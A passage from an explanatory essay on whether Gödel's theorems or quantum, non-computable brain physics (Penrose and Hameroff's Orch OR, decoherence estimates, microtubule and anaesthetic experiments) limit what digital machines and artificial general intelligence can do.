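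Lucas can answer this objection because he denies that any algorithm could carry out the method. Suppose we add G(F) to F, then add the new system's Gödel sentence, and so on. After infinitely many steps, we can combine everything so far into one system and find a Gödel sentence for that. To continue, we need names for ever larger infinite stages, called *transfinite ordinals*, and no algorithm can name all the stages we would need. Lucas is confident that people can always use their ingenuity to invent new names when the old ones run out, but nobody has shown that we can do so without limit. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks any person will eventually get stuck. If Lucas just assumes that people never would, he is again assuming that minds exceed algorithms.

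### Fallible people and unreadable programs

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including its own Gödel sentence. So perhaps people are inconsistent machines.

Lucas replies that people's inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies. When we notice a contradiction in our beliefs we try to get rid of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything, such as that 2 + 2 = 5. But a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time without doing much harm. Bertrand Russell found one in a system of logic that Gottlob Frege had built with great care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives another example of undetected error, from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map,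 and nobody found the mistake in it until 1890.

Penrose deals with such cases by separating ordinary errors, which mathematicians can correct by their own standards, from what they regard as "unassailably" true. Only the unassailable beliefs have to be free of error. McDermott finds this distinction too vague. It is also hard to test, because if a supposedly unassailable belief turned out to be false, one could always say it had never been unassailable.

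The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, doesn't rely on human error to answer Penrose. He has some sympathy with the idea that people have a sound underlying competence, even if they sometimes slip. He also thinks that treating error as the argument's only flaw would concede too much. It would mean that some of our arithmetical ability is beyond any sound formal system, and that we have this ability because we are unsound, which is hardly plausible.

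A better objection, made by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf in 1967, is that Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that a person is a Turing machine but can't find out which one. If she doesn't know which formal system F describes her, she can't write down G(F).

Lucas answers that the mechanist has to specify the machine, and that if the specification is enormously complicated, other mathematicians and computers could help interpret it. Penrose answers that mathematical proof consists of simple, obvious steps. In *The Emperor's New Mind* he wrote that an algorithm too obscure for us ever to know its validity would go against what mathematics is about. In *Shadows of the Mind* he argued that we can see that each axiom of F is true and each of its rules valid, since we would not rely on rules we found fundamentally dubious. It would then follow that we can know F is sound.

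Chalmers thinks this is one of the least convincing parts of the book. If F comes from a simulation of a whole human brain, it will be a huge computation that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", and it will not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert it into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the computation. A mathematician doesn't find her own reasoning dubious just because she can't analyse the neural processes behind it.

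Putnam adds that having the full text of a program is not the same as understanding it. This is true of today's neural networks, whose developers have all the parameters but still can't say in general what the networks will do.

Krajewski illustrates Benacerraf's point with a robot called Luke. Luke evolves on the Moon over many generations of self-replicating machines, and he happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Human scientists might copy his program, but they could not tell from it whether he was consistent or whether he matched Lucas. Luke could also point out that if Lucas is consistent, the Gödel sentence for Lucas is true.

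### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument, which Penrose gives mostly through a dialogue with a robot mathematician. Chalmers, who thought most commentators had missed it, considers it much more interesting. It does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. In Chalmers's simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. A mathematician assumes "I am F", meaning that the formal system F captures all her powers of reasoning.
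2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound. So, on this assumption, F is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so the system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound as well.
3. She therefore knows that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
5. But on her assumption she is now equivalent to F′, because she is F together with the knowledge that she is F.
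6. So F′ both can and cannot establish G(F′), which is a contradiction. She is not F.
7. The same reasoning works for any formal system, so no formal system captures her powers of reasoning.

This shows only that she cannot *know* that she is F, because steps 2 and 3 use that knowledge. Chalmers thinks even this would be troubling for supporters of AI. If neuroscientists discovered that a certain program described her reasoning, she could derive a contradiction from the discovery as soon as she accepted it.

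Chalmers replies that the contradiction comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound, which step 2 relies on. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he argues that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is F.

To show this, he makes modest assumptions about her. If she can establish a statement, she can also establish that she believes it. She knows this about herself, and she knows that she can draw simple logical inferences. She can also do ordinary arithmetic, and can then use the same trick as in G(F) to construct a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S".

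Suppose she believed S. She would then believe that she did not believe S, because that is what S means. But she knows her own beliefs, so she would also believe that she did believe S, and her beliefs would be contradictory. So if her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe S, which means that S is true. She can follow this reasoning, and if she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent, she can conclude that S is true. But then she believes S, which makes her beliefs contradictory.

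This derivation applies equally whether she is a computer, a mind that runs on non-computable physics, or an immaterial soul. Chalmers concludes that we should give up the claim to be completely certain that we are sound. We can still think it very likely, just as we can be confident in a bridge without a mathematical proof that it will never fall.

Penrose replied that Chalmers's contradiction disappears if we consider only arithmetical statements that assert that every number has some checkable property. He also said that the mathematician only needs to *be* equivalent to F, not to know that she is. Krajewski thinks neither move works. If the mathematician doesn't know that she is equivalent to F, then knowing that her own reasoning is sound does not tell her that F is sound. Similarly, someone can know that her phone works without knowing that the phone with a particular serial number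 works, if she doesn't know that phone is hers.

### Gödel's own conclusion

One can reject all these arguments and still doubt that the mind is a computer. The logician Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995), calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He observes that a formal system could in principle find a proof by generating every possible proof, whereas mathematicians use rules of thumb, insight and inspiration. Yet he says Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his view. He lists technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems, but says that correcting them would make the main case neither better nor worse. His observation about mathematicians describes how people find proofs and doesn't address which proofs a computer could find. Modern theorem-proving programs don't search blindly through every possible proof either.

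Gödel was also convinced that the mind is not a machine, but he thought that his theorems alone did not prove it. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. An absolutely unsolvable problem is one that no proof a human could conceive would settle.

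Suppose some machine F produces exactly the arithmetical statements that an idealised human could prove, and that such a human proves only truths. F is then consistent, so G(F) is true and F does not prove it. The idealised human can't prove G(F) either, because she proves exactly what F proves. She also can't prove its negation, because it is false, so no human proof can settle G(F).

Gödel believed that human reason could in principle answer every mathematical question, which would imply that the mind is not a machine. Lucas is right that Gödel shared his conclusion, but Gödel held it as a conviction and did not think his theorems proved it. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by observation. But they could not prove that it was equivalent, he said, or even that all its theorems about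 whole numbers were correct.

Koellner has made these claims precise by listing explicit axioms for truth and for what an idealised human mind can prove. The axioms are generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mind knows every truth of pure logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and everything it knows is true. It even knows this about itself, one statement at a time. (This avoids Chalmers's contradiction because the formal language has no way to construct a sentence like S.) The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these axioms. He and Timothy Carlson also worked out which versions of the claim that the mind is a machine are compatible with them:

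| Claim | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the idealised mind proves | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows to do this | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Similarly, these axioms allow a mind to know that it is a Turing machine without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had proved that the mind is not a machine had proved only the impossibility in the last row. His axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assume. If so, no argument from their assumptions can prove that the mind is not a machine.

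Penrose's second argument needs richer axioms because it applies the word "true" to statements that themselves contain it. Such statements easily produce paradoxes like the liar ("this sentence is not true"), and logicians disagree about how to handle them. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a system that allows them. Penrose's argument is invalid in this system, which still proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half of it.

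The result depends partly on which theory of truth one chooses. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. He also finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's broader strategy gives a sound argument against mechanism, but he considers that argument intuitively implausible. The formal work therefore does not rule out every such argument against mechanism, but it shows that the anti-mechanist needs assumptions well beyond Gödel's theorems, and that these are at least as open to dispute as the conclusion.

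*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) quotes Koellner's suggestion that both halves of the disjunction are probably "absolutely undecidable" themselves, meaning that neither can ever be settled. The logician George Boolos had a more basic worry, which Feferman shares, that it is not obvious what it means to say that a human mind *is* a Turing machine, and that Gödel's theorems do not explain it.

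### What would follow for general intelligence

If the argument did succeed, it would show that no program produces exactly the arithmetical statements that an idealised mathematician could prove with unlimited time. Koellner explicitly excludes creativity, moral judgement and falling in love from his version of the question.

It would also tell us little about real people, who prove only finitely many theorems in a lifetime. A lookup table could hold them all, and the philosopher David Boyer made much the same objection to Lucas in 1983. Lucas replied that he meant what a person is able to do, which goes beyond what they actually do. Philosophers of mind can reasonably care about that ability, but AGI is a matter of performance.

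Aaronson notes that Penrose accepts in *Shadows of the Mind* that such a table could simulate a mathematician. Penrose denies only that this is a "proper" simulation, because nothing about the table gives us reason to believe its statements are true. Aaronson thinks this abandons Penrose's central claim that computers cannot even simulate human intelligence. If Penrose instead means that no reasonably *short* program could do so, his claim is about tractability, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

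In practice, a computer might never need the ability in question. A program with the axioms of set theory can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano Arithmetic, and with stronger axioms it can prove the Gödel sentence of set theory. Chalmers points out that nobody doubts we can see that everyday mathematical methods are sound. Penrose's argument depends on extreme cases, where mathematicians have been adding Gödel sentences through ever larger infinite stages. A computer that fell behind only in those cases could still do nearly all the mathematics that anyone uses, as well as design drugs or run a company.

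A computer could also learn from an outside source that it is consistent, which, as Chalmers notes, Gödel's theorem does not rule out. If human mathematicians really could see that a computer's reasoning was consistent, they could tell it so. The computer could then add this as an axiom and prove the Gödel sentence of its original system.

Lucas himself allowed in 1961 that people might one day make a mind out of silicon, but he said it would then no longer be a machine. Whether we call it a machine makes little difference to the risks it might pose.

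The argument would limit general intelligence only if one could also show that people use a non-computable ability in ordinary tasks such as planning or persuasion, and that no program could do those tasks as well by other means. Penrose thinks that conscious understanding in general depends on a non-computable process, which he looks for in the quantum physics of brain cells.

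## Quantum and non-computable processes in the brain

To find room for a non-computable process in the brain, Penrose looks to quantum physics. Discussions of his idea often run together three claims of very different strength:

- *Quantum effects.* Some processes in brain cells depend on quantum physics in ways that matter to the cell.
- *Quantum computation.* The brain uses superposition and entanglement to process information.
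- *Non-computability.* The brain does something that no Turing machine could do.

The claim about quantum effects is the easiest to accept, since all chemistry depends on quantum physics. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, point out that the retina can register single photons. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, mention photosynthesis and the magnetic sense of birds as cases where living things seem to use quantum effects. None of this is much of a problem for a digital computer. For example, a program that models the retina can use a random number to decide when a photon arrives.

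### What a quantum computer can compute

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a *qubit*, the unit of information in a quantum computer, can be in a superposition of both. Physicists describe it with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude.

Describing two qubits takes four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, because entangled qubits cannot be described separately. In general, describing n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes. A quantum computer changes the amplitudes in a series of steps. A good program makes the amplitudes for wrong answers cancel out and those for right answers add up.

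A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer by arithmetic. It writes down every amplitude to enough digits, updates the amplitudes at each step, and calculates the probabilities of the outcomes at the end. So a Turing machine can compute every function that a quantum computer can.

With known methods, a classical computer can need far more memory or time than a quantum computer to do the same computation. Simulating 50 qubits by storing their full quantum state takes 2^50 numbers, or about 10^15, which would fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Each additional qubit doubles the total. Other methods need much less memory but can take exponentially more time. Shortcuts exist for some special kinds of quantum computation. Most experts doubt that a general shortcut exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

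If the brain were a quantum computer, the obstacle for digital machines would be the time and memory needed to simulate it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, distinguish four combinations of hardware and algorithm, one of which is a quantum algorithm for general intelligence simulated on a classical machine. Whether the simulation would be practical depends on how many qubits the algorithm keeps entangled and for how long.

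The difficulty would also apply only to programs that imitate the brain's method. Quantum computers have large known advantages on certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers, and people are terrible at those. That would be odd if human thinking relied on a powerful quantum computer. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, Aaronson notes the lack of evidence that brains can efficiently solve NP-hard problems, which include many kinds of scheduling and have no known fast general method.

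### Why randomness is not hypercomputation

Quantum measurements have random results, and an ordinary Turing machine has no randomness in it. This can look like the missing non-computable ingredient.

A fair coin tossed forever would almost certainly produce a non-computable sequence, meaning one that no program can output. Programs can be numbered, so the chance that any of them exactly matches the tosses is zero. In this narrow sense, the coin does something no program can, but nobody can use the sequence to answer a question, because the results are random.

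To solve the halting problem with the help of coins, a program would have to give the right answer more often than not for every input. Suppose a program does this for some question. An ordinary program, without coins, can then answer the question too:

1. It runs the coin-tossing program on every possible sequence of tosses, starting with short sequences and moving on to longer ones.
2. It adds up the probability of each answer. If the program tosses three coins, for example, and answers "yes" for six of the eight possible sequences, "yes" has a probability of 6/8.
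3. As soon as one answer's total passes one half, that answer must be the right one.

This may take far longer than tossing the coins, but it computes the same function. Coins therefore cannot make a non-computable function computable.

Randomness in the brain would not stop a computer from behaving like a person either, since a computer can get random numbers from a noisy electronic component. Penrose therefore needs a process whose outcome is neither determined by an algorithm nor random with probabilities that an algorithm could calculate.

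Descriptions of his theory sometimes fail to distinguish non-computable processes from random ones. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) describes the process as operating on information in a "non-computational way", but also as unpredictable and probabilistic. A program with a source of random numbers might be able to reproduce outcomes that were only unpredictable and probabilistic.

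### Where Penrose looks for a non-computable process

Quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system changes. Until someone measures the system, its amplitudes change smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and solvable by computer to any desired accuracy. When someone measures it, the superposition collapses to a single result at random. The theory doesn't specify exactly what counts as a measurement.

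One response, from the physicist Hugh Everett, is that collapse never happens and every result occurs in its own branch of reality. According to Aaronson, Penrose agrees that quantum mechanics in its present form implies this, but finds it so absurd that he thinks the theory must be changed.

Penrose proposes that collapse is a physical event caused by gravity, which he calls *objective reduction*. In general relativity, mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two positions therefore produces a superposition of two curvatures, and Penrose thinks such a state is unstable. It lasts for a time of about

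t ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E_G is roughly the energy needed to pull the two superposed copies of the mass apart against their gravitational attraction. Displacing more mass increases E_G and makes the collapse happen sooner.

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across that form part of the internal scaffolding of cells. Their walls usually consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. Each neuron contains about a billion tubulins, according to Hameroff and Penrose's *Consciousness in the universe* (2014). In most cells, microtubules disassemble whenever the cell divides. Neurons don't divide, so their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely, and Hameroff and Penrose think this makes them suitable for storing information.

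They call their combined theory *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch OR. Hameroff describes the sequence of events in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*:

1. Each tubulin can be in either of two states, which represent 0 and 1.
2. A tubulin can also be in a superposition of the two and act as a qubit. Tubulins become entangled with others in the same neuron, and with tubulins in other neurons through *gap junctions*, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells.
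3. The entangled tubulins carry out a quantum computation according to the Schrödinger equation. Signals from synapses, memory and other factors "orchestrate" it.
4. As more tubulins join the superposition, E_G grows. After a time of about ħ/E_G, the superposition collapses.
5. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and every tubulin involved ends up in a definite state. Which states they end up in is the non-computable part.
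6. These states affect whether the neurons fire and how strong their synapses become.

In early versions of Hameroff and Penrose's theory, the two states of a tubulin were two shapes of the protein. They now use two orientations of its electric dipole, which is the separation of positive and negative charge within the protein. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* describes the qubit as a pattern of these dipoles along a spiral path around the microtubule.

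### A worked example

Electrical activity in the brain often shows a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second, which Hameroff and Penrose regard as the best measurable correlate of consciousness. One collapse per cycle means a collapse every 25 milliseconds. The formula then gives

E_G ≈ ħ / t = (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) / (0.025 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10^-33 joules

Ma and Wang report that this corresponds to about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon atoms. Pulling a carbon nucleus away from a copy of itself against their gravity, when the two start roughly a nucleus's width apart, takes about 10^-47 joules. That is about 10^-43 joules for a tubulin and 2 × 10^-33 joules for 2 × 10^10 of them.

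E_G is about a trillion times smaller than the typical energy of random molecular motion at body temperature, which is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. This doesn't refute the theory, because E_G sets how long the superposition lasts and doesn't have to move anything. But the theory does require a very weak effect to end the superposition amid constant, much stronger disturbances.

Since 2014, Hameroff and Penrose have also considered much faster collapses. If one happens every ten-millionth of a second, the superposition needs to survive for only that long, but it must include about 10^15 tubulins, or one ten-thousandth of all the tubulin in the brain. To explain why perceptions still take hundreds of milliseconds, they suggest that microtubules vibrate at slightly different frequencies and produce slower "beats", as two slightly out-of-tune strings do.

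The formula gives the time of the collapse, which is easy to compute, but not its outcome. No equation in these accounts of the theory makes the outcome non-computable. Hameroff and Penrose infer from Gödel's theorem that human understanding must come from some non-computable effect, and they look for where in physics such an effect could occur. If the Gödel argument fails, even a successful test of the rest of Orch OR would give little reason to think the brain does anything non-computable.

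Hameroff and Penrose give one other reason to think standard models of neurons are missing something. In recordings from awake animals, the threshold voltage at which a neuron fires varied considerably from one firing to the next. They suggest that some additional factor inside the cell, possibly related to consciousness, helps determine whether the neuron fires. But a varying threshold could have many causes, and it isn't specific evidence for quantum physics, let alone for a non-computable process.

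### How long a superposition could survive

A superposition lasts only until something in its surroundings carries away information about which state the system is in. The system then behaves as if it were in one state or the other. Physicists call this *decoherence*, and it does not require gravity.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Tegmark (1999) estimates how quickly decoherence would destroy quantum superpositions in the brain. He illustrates the process with a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule that hits the grain bounces off differently depending on where the grain is, so a single collision is enough to destroy the superposition. Slowing the grain down by friction takes vastly more collisions. Tegmark suspects that some people who expect large-scale quantum behaviour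 in the brain have confused the timescale of decoherence with that of friction.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) flow in through its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside, about 10 nanometres apart. Collisions would destroy a single ion's superposition in about 10^-14 seconds. Because losing the superposition of any one ion would destroy that of the whole neuron, the neuron's would last a millionth as long, or about 10^-20 seconds.

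For microtubules, Tegmark considered a "kink", a change in electrical polarisation that travels along the tube. He assumed the kink carried a charge of about a thousand electrons and was in a superposition of two places. The electrical influence of just the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy this superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. He ignored collisions with water molecules, which would shorten the time further.

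The processes that matter for thought take between 10^-3 and 10^-1 seconds, so even the microtubule superposition would disappear ten billion times too quickly to play a part in them. Tegmark concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain as a classical neural network. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, accepts his estimates and calls large-scale quantum coherence in the brain very implausible.

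Hagan and colleagues, who include Hameroff, agree that a neuron can't be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but they say Orch OR never required this. They object to the microtubule estimate on several grounds:

- Tegmark analysed a different model. In Orch OR, as they present it, there is no travelling kink. Each tubulin is in a superposition of two states whose atomic nuclei are only about the width of a nucleus apart. This is some seven orders of magnitude less than the separation Tegmark used, so the surroundings have much more trouble telling the states apart.
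- Ions in the surrounding fluid largely cancel out tubulin's electric charge. What is left is the weaker influence of its dipole.
- Water and protein also weaken electrical forces, by a factor they put conservatively at 10.

With these corrections, Tegmark's formula gives 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They then propose two forms of protection. Energy from the cell's metabolism could keep the nearby water in an ordered state, much as a steady energy supply keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. The protein actin could also form a gel that shields bundles of microtubules while they compute, then dissolves so that the result can reach the rest of the cell. With the gel, they estimate 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds.

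| Superposition | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10^-13 |
| Tubulin states, corrected formula (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Bundle of microtubules in actin gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Needed for Orch OR at 40 collapses per second | 2.5 × 10^-2 |
| Needed for Orch OR at 10 million collapses per second | 10^-7 |

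The complaint that Tegmark analysed the wrong model seems fair. But without the gel, the corrected coherence time is still at least 250 times too short for 40 collapses per second. The longer estimate, which includes the gel, depends on protective effects that Hagan and colleagues proposed but did not measure in a living neuron.

The corrected figure is long enough for the faster version of the theory. But Hagan and colleagues calculated it from the dipole moment of tubulin and did not adjust it for the billions or more of tubulins that have to share a single superposition. If disturbing any one of them can spoil the shared state, as with the ions in Tegmark's neuron, the superposition would last for a much shorter time. Hagan and colleagues offer another conjecture, that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might allow *error correction*, in which a quantum computer spreads information over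 many qubits so that it can repair damage to a few.

Hagan and colleagues also object that in Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, whereas in practice physicists cool their equipment to preserve quantum states. But they acknowledge that their corrected formula has the same feature, so the objection also applies to their own estimates of 10^-5 seconds and longer.

### Experiments on collapse

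Physicists can test gravitational collapse without involving brains. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi also had a theory of it, with much the same formula for the collapse time, and Hameroff and Penrose refer to the "Diósi–Penrose" scheme. In Diósi's version, collapse also jostles particles slightly. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so ordinary matter should steadily emit faint radiation.

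Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory, deep under an Italian mountain that blocks most cosmic rays. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* reports that they refuted Diósi's prediction. Penrose's version involves no such radiation, so it remains possible.

Tests like this can rule out particular collapse theories, but they could not establish any of the three claims about the brain. Even if an experiment confirmed gravitational collapse, which Orch OR requires, someone would still have to show that collapse happens in neurons, that neurons use it, and that its outcomes are non-computable.

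### Experiments on microtubules

Several groups have looked for quantum behaviour in microtubules. Much of this work involves tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In one experiment that Ma and Wang describe, researchers used the fading of this glow to measure how far the absorbed energy travelled along the microtubule, which was about 6.6 nanometres. Ma and Wang think this distance is hard to explain by energy hopping at random from one molecule to the next, and that a quantum wave spread over several molecules is a more natural explanation. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shortened the distance.

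In 2024 another group reported *superradiance* in large networks of microtubules. Superradiance is a quantum effect in which many molecules share absorbed energy and release it together, faster than they would on their own. Tens of thousands of tryptophan molecules seemed to take part.

Both results support the claim about quantum effects, but neither involved a computation. The distance of 6.6 nanometres is shorter than a single tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres long, whereas Orch OR needs entanglement across many neurons. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, an attempt to strengthen the theory, concedes that nobody has yet shown such entanglement. Most of the optical experiments also used material outside a living body, and it is uncertain whether the same effects occur in a working brain.

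Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that microtubules resonate at many frequencies, from thousands to trillions of cycles per second. More recently, the group found that changing these resonances in cultured neurons affected how the neurons fired. If this is confirmed, microtubules have a larger role in signalling than most models give them. But resonance alone isn't evidence of quantum computation, since classical objects such as bells also resonate. At the 2016 symposium where Aaronson debated Penrose, members of the audience complained that nobody had replicated the microtubule experiments Penrose cited. Ma and Wang still call for independent confirmation.

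### Experiments with anaesthetics

Anaesthetics remove consciousness while leaving much other brain activity intact. Hameroff thinks they do this by entering pockets in tubulin and disrupting its quantum vibrations. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make it harder for an anaesthetic to work.

In 2024 Michael Wiest's neuroscience laboratory tested this by giving rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, followed by the anaesthetic isoflurane. A rat placed on its back normally turns over at once, and researchers count it as unconscious when it stops doing so. The treated rats were harder to anaesthetise by this measure. A later study in mice, with different drugs that act on microtubules, broadly replicated the result. Another study found that surgical patients who had previously received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that also stabilise microtubules, differed in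 their sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics.

These findings suggest that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules. But microtubules also carry cargo around the neuron and help maintain its shape, so a drug that stabilises them could change an animal's response to an anaesthetic without any quantum effects. The patients had also had cancer and chemotherapy, which could affect their sensitivity in other ways. None of these studies measured a superposition, so they don't directly support even the claim about quantum effects.

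A more specific test would use the *Meyer–Overton correlation*, the observation that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in fat are more potent. If Hameroff is right, more potent anaesthetics should dampen quantum oscillations in microtubules more strongly. According to Ma and Wang, the only support for this so far comes from a computer model of tubulin. They recommend measuring microtubule signals and brain activity in the same animals as they lose consciousness, and checking whether any changes are larger than ordinary heat and noise could explain. Even a positive result would not prove that the brain performs quantum computation or does anything non-computable.

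### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different mechanism meant to avoid decoherence. Some atomic nuclei have a property called spin, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. The spin of a phosphorus nucleus interacts only weakly with its surroundings, so it may stay in a quantum state much longer than an ion or an electric dipole.

Phosphate is common in cells. Fisher suggests that chemical reactions can produce pairs of phosphates whose phosphorus atoms have entangled spins, and that these phosphates combine with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules. Entangled clusters could then end up in different neurons, where their spins would influence whether they stick to other clusters and break apart. Clusters that break apart release calcium, which helps trigger signals between neurons, so distant neurons might fire in a coordinated way.

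If all these steps worked, they would support the claim about quantum computation, which the microtubule experiments could not do. But Fisher's proposal would not support non-computability, because it relies on standard quantum mechanics, so a Turing machine could still simulate the process, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation.

Tegmark's general objection to mechanisms of this kind is that even if some part of the brain stayed in a quantum state for a long time, it would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons, which are constantly decohering. This is a good argument against a lasting quantum state that includes both that part and the neurons. It is weaker against a quantum process that stays isolated while it computes and then passes its result to the neurons, as a quantum computer does when someone reads out its answer.

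Ma and Wang also discuss brain-scanning experiments by Christian Kerskens, who interprets some of the signals as non-classical. If he is right, the signals are evidence for quantum effects on a much larger scale than single molecules, and perhaps for quantum computation, but again not for non-computability.

### Aaronson's reply to Penrose

Aaronson disagrees with Penrose about nearly everything here, but admires him for recognising that a sceptic who thinks brains differ fundamentally from computers should name the physical property that makes the difference. Pointing out that the brain is parallel or learns from experience isn't enough, because computers can have those features too. Searle's appeal to the brain's "biological causal powers" doesn't help either, since he doesn't explain what they are. Aaronson thinks Penrose is almost the only sceptic who has tried to name such a property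 and who understands that doing so takes new laws of physics.

At the symposium, Penrose argued from evolution instead of from Gödel's theorem. He said that natural selection could not have produced an algorithm for proving theorems, because it would not have helped our ancestors escape from predators. Selection must have given us a general capacity for understanding, which we can also apply to mathematics, and which Penrose considers non-algorithmic. Aaronson replies that in biology, claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record. Penrose's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises, because a general capacity, though more useful than a specialised one, could still be an algorithm.

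Aaronson's main disagreement is about physics. He accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis, at least for a Turing machine with access to random numbers. When a biologist asked how he could be confident of this for the brain, given how little we know about neuroscience, he said the question was settled at a deeper level. If the brain obeys the Standard Model of particle physics plus Newtonian gravity, then a big enough computer with the right starting data could simulate it atom by atom. Quantum mechanics has passed every test for 90 years, he argued, and we should keep assuming it is correct until an experiment finds a deviation. (His answer addresses only non-computability, not the cost of such a simulation.)

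Aaronson also doubts that non-computable physics would explain what Penrose wants it to explain. A device that solves the halting problem seems to him just as "robotic" as a Turing machine. In his view, putting one in the brain would give it more powerful hardware without making consciousness any less mysterious.

Aaronson takes more seriously the idea that a person's behaviour or identity might depend on the brain's exact quantum state. If it did, nobody could make a good enough copy of that person, because the *no-cloning theorem* rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. He thinks it's an open question whether it does. But this would be an obstacle only to copying a particular person, and general intelligence doesn't require that.

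### Building a machine that uses the same physics

Even if Penrose is right about everything, Orch OR describes physical events that follow laws, whether or not those laws are computable. Hameroff and Penrose say that collapse has always happened throughout the universe and that the brain evolved to make use of it. If evolution could arrange matter to do this, engineers might learn to do so as well, as Chalmers argued about non-algorithmic processes in general. Aaronson's comparison with a hardware upgrade suggests the same conclusion, because engineers can often copy an upgrade once they know how it works.

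An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough. Its designers try to protect its qubits from every kind of collapse until the computation ends, and its results follow the standard rules of quantum mechanics, which a Turing machine can simulate. A machine based on Orch OR would need to superpose enough mass for gravity to end the superposition before the surroundings did. Perrier and Bennett put the coherence times of current quantum hardware at microseconds to milliseconds, even in carefully controlled conditions. Engineers would also have to find out how the brain uses the outcomes, which the theory doesn't yet explain in any detail. Using biological parts might be a shortcut, since tubulin assembles itself into microtubules.

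If such a machine worked, Penrose's claim that no digital computer can understand anything could still be true. But the machine would be an artificial system with whatever abilities the non-computable process gives people.

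## Continuous and chaotic dynamics that digital machines only approximate

An argument against digital minds can rest on classical physics alone. In classical physics, the voltage across a neuron's membrane and the concentration of a chemical at a synapse vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round every quantity to one of a finite list of numbers. If the brain is an *analogue* device, meaning one that computes directly with continuous physical quantities, a digital copy always leaves something out, and the dispute is about whether intelligence depends on what is missing.

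### Networks with exact weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out what an idealised neural network could compute if its parts were perfectly precise. In their networks signals can loop back, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), the power of such a network depends on which numbers can serve as weights:

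- With whole numbers, it is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory.
- With fractions, it can imitate any Turing machine.
- With arbitrary real numbers, including non-computable ones, it can do more than any Turing machine.

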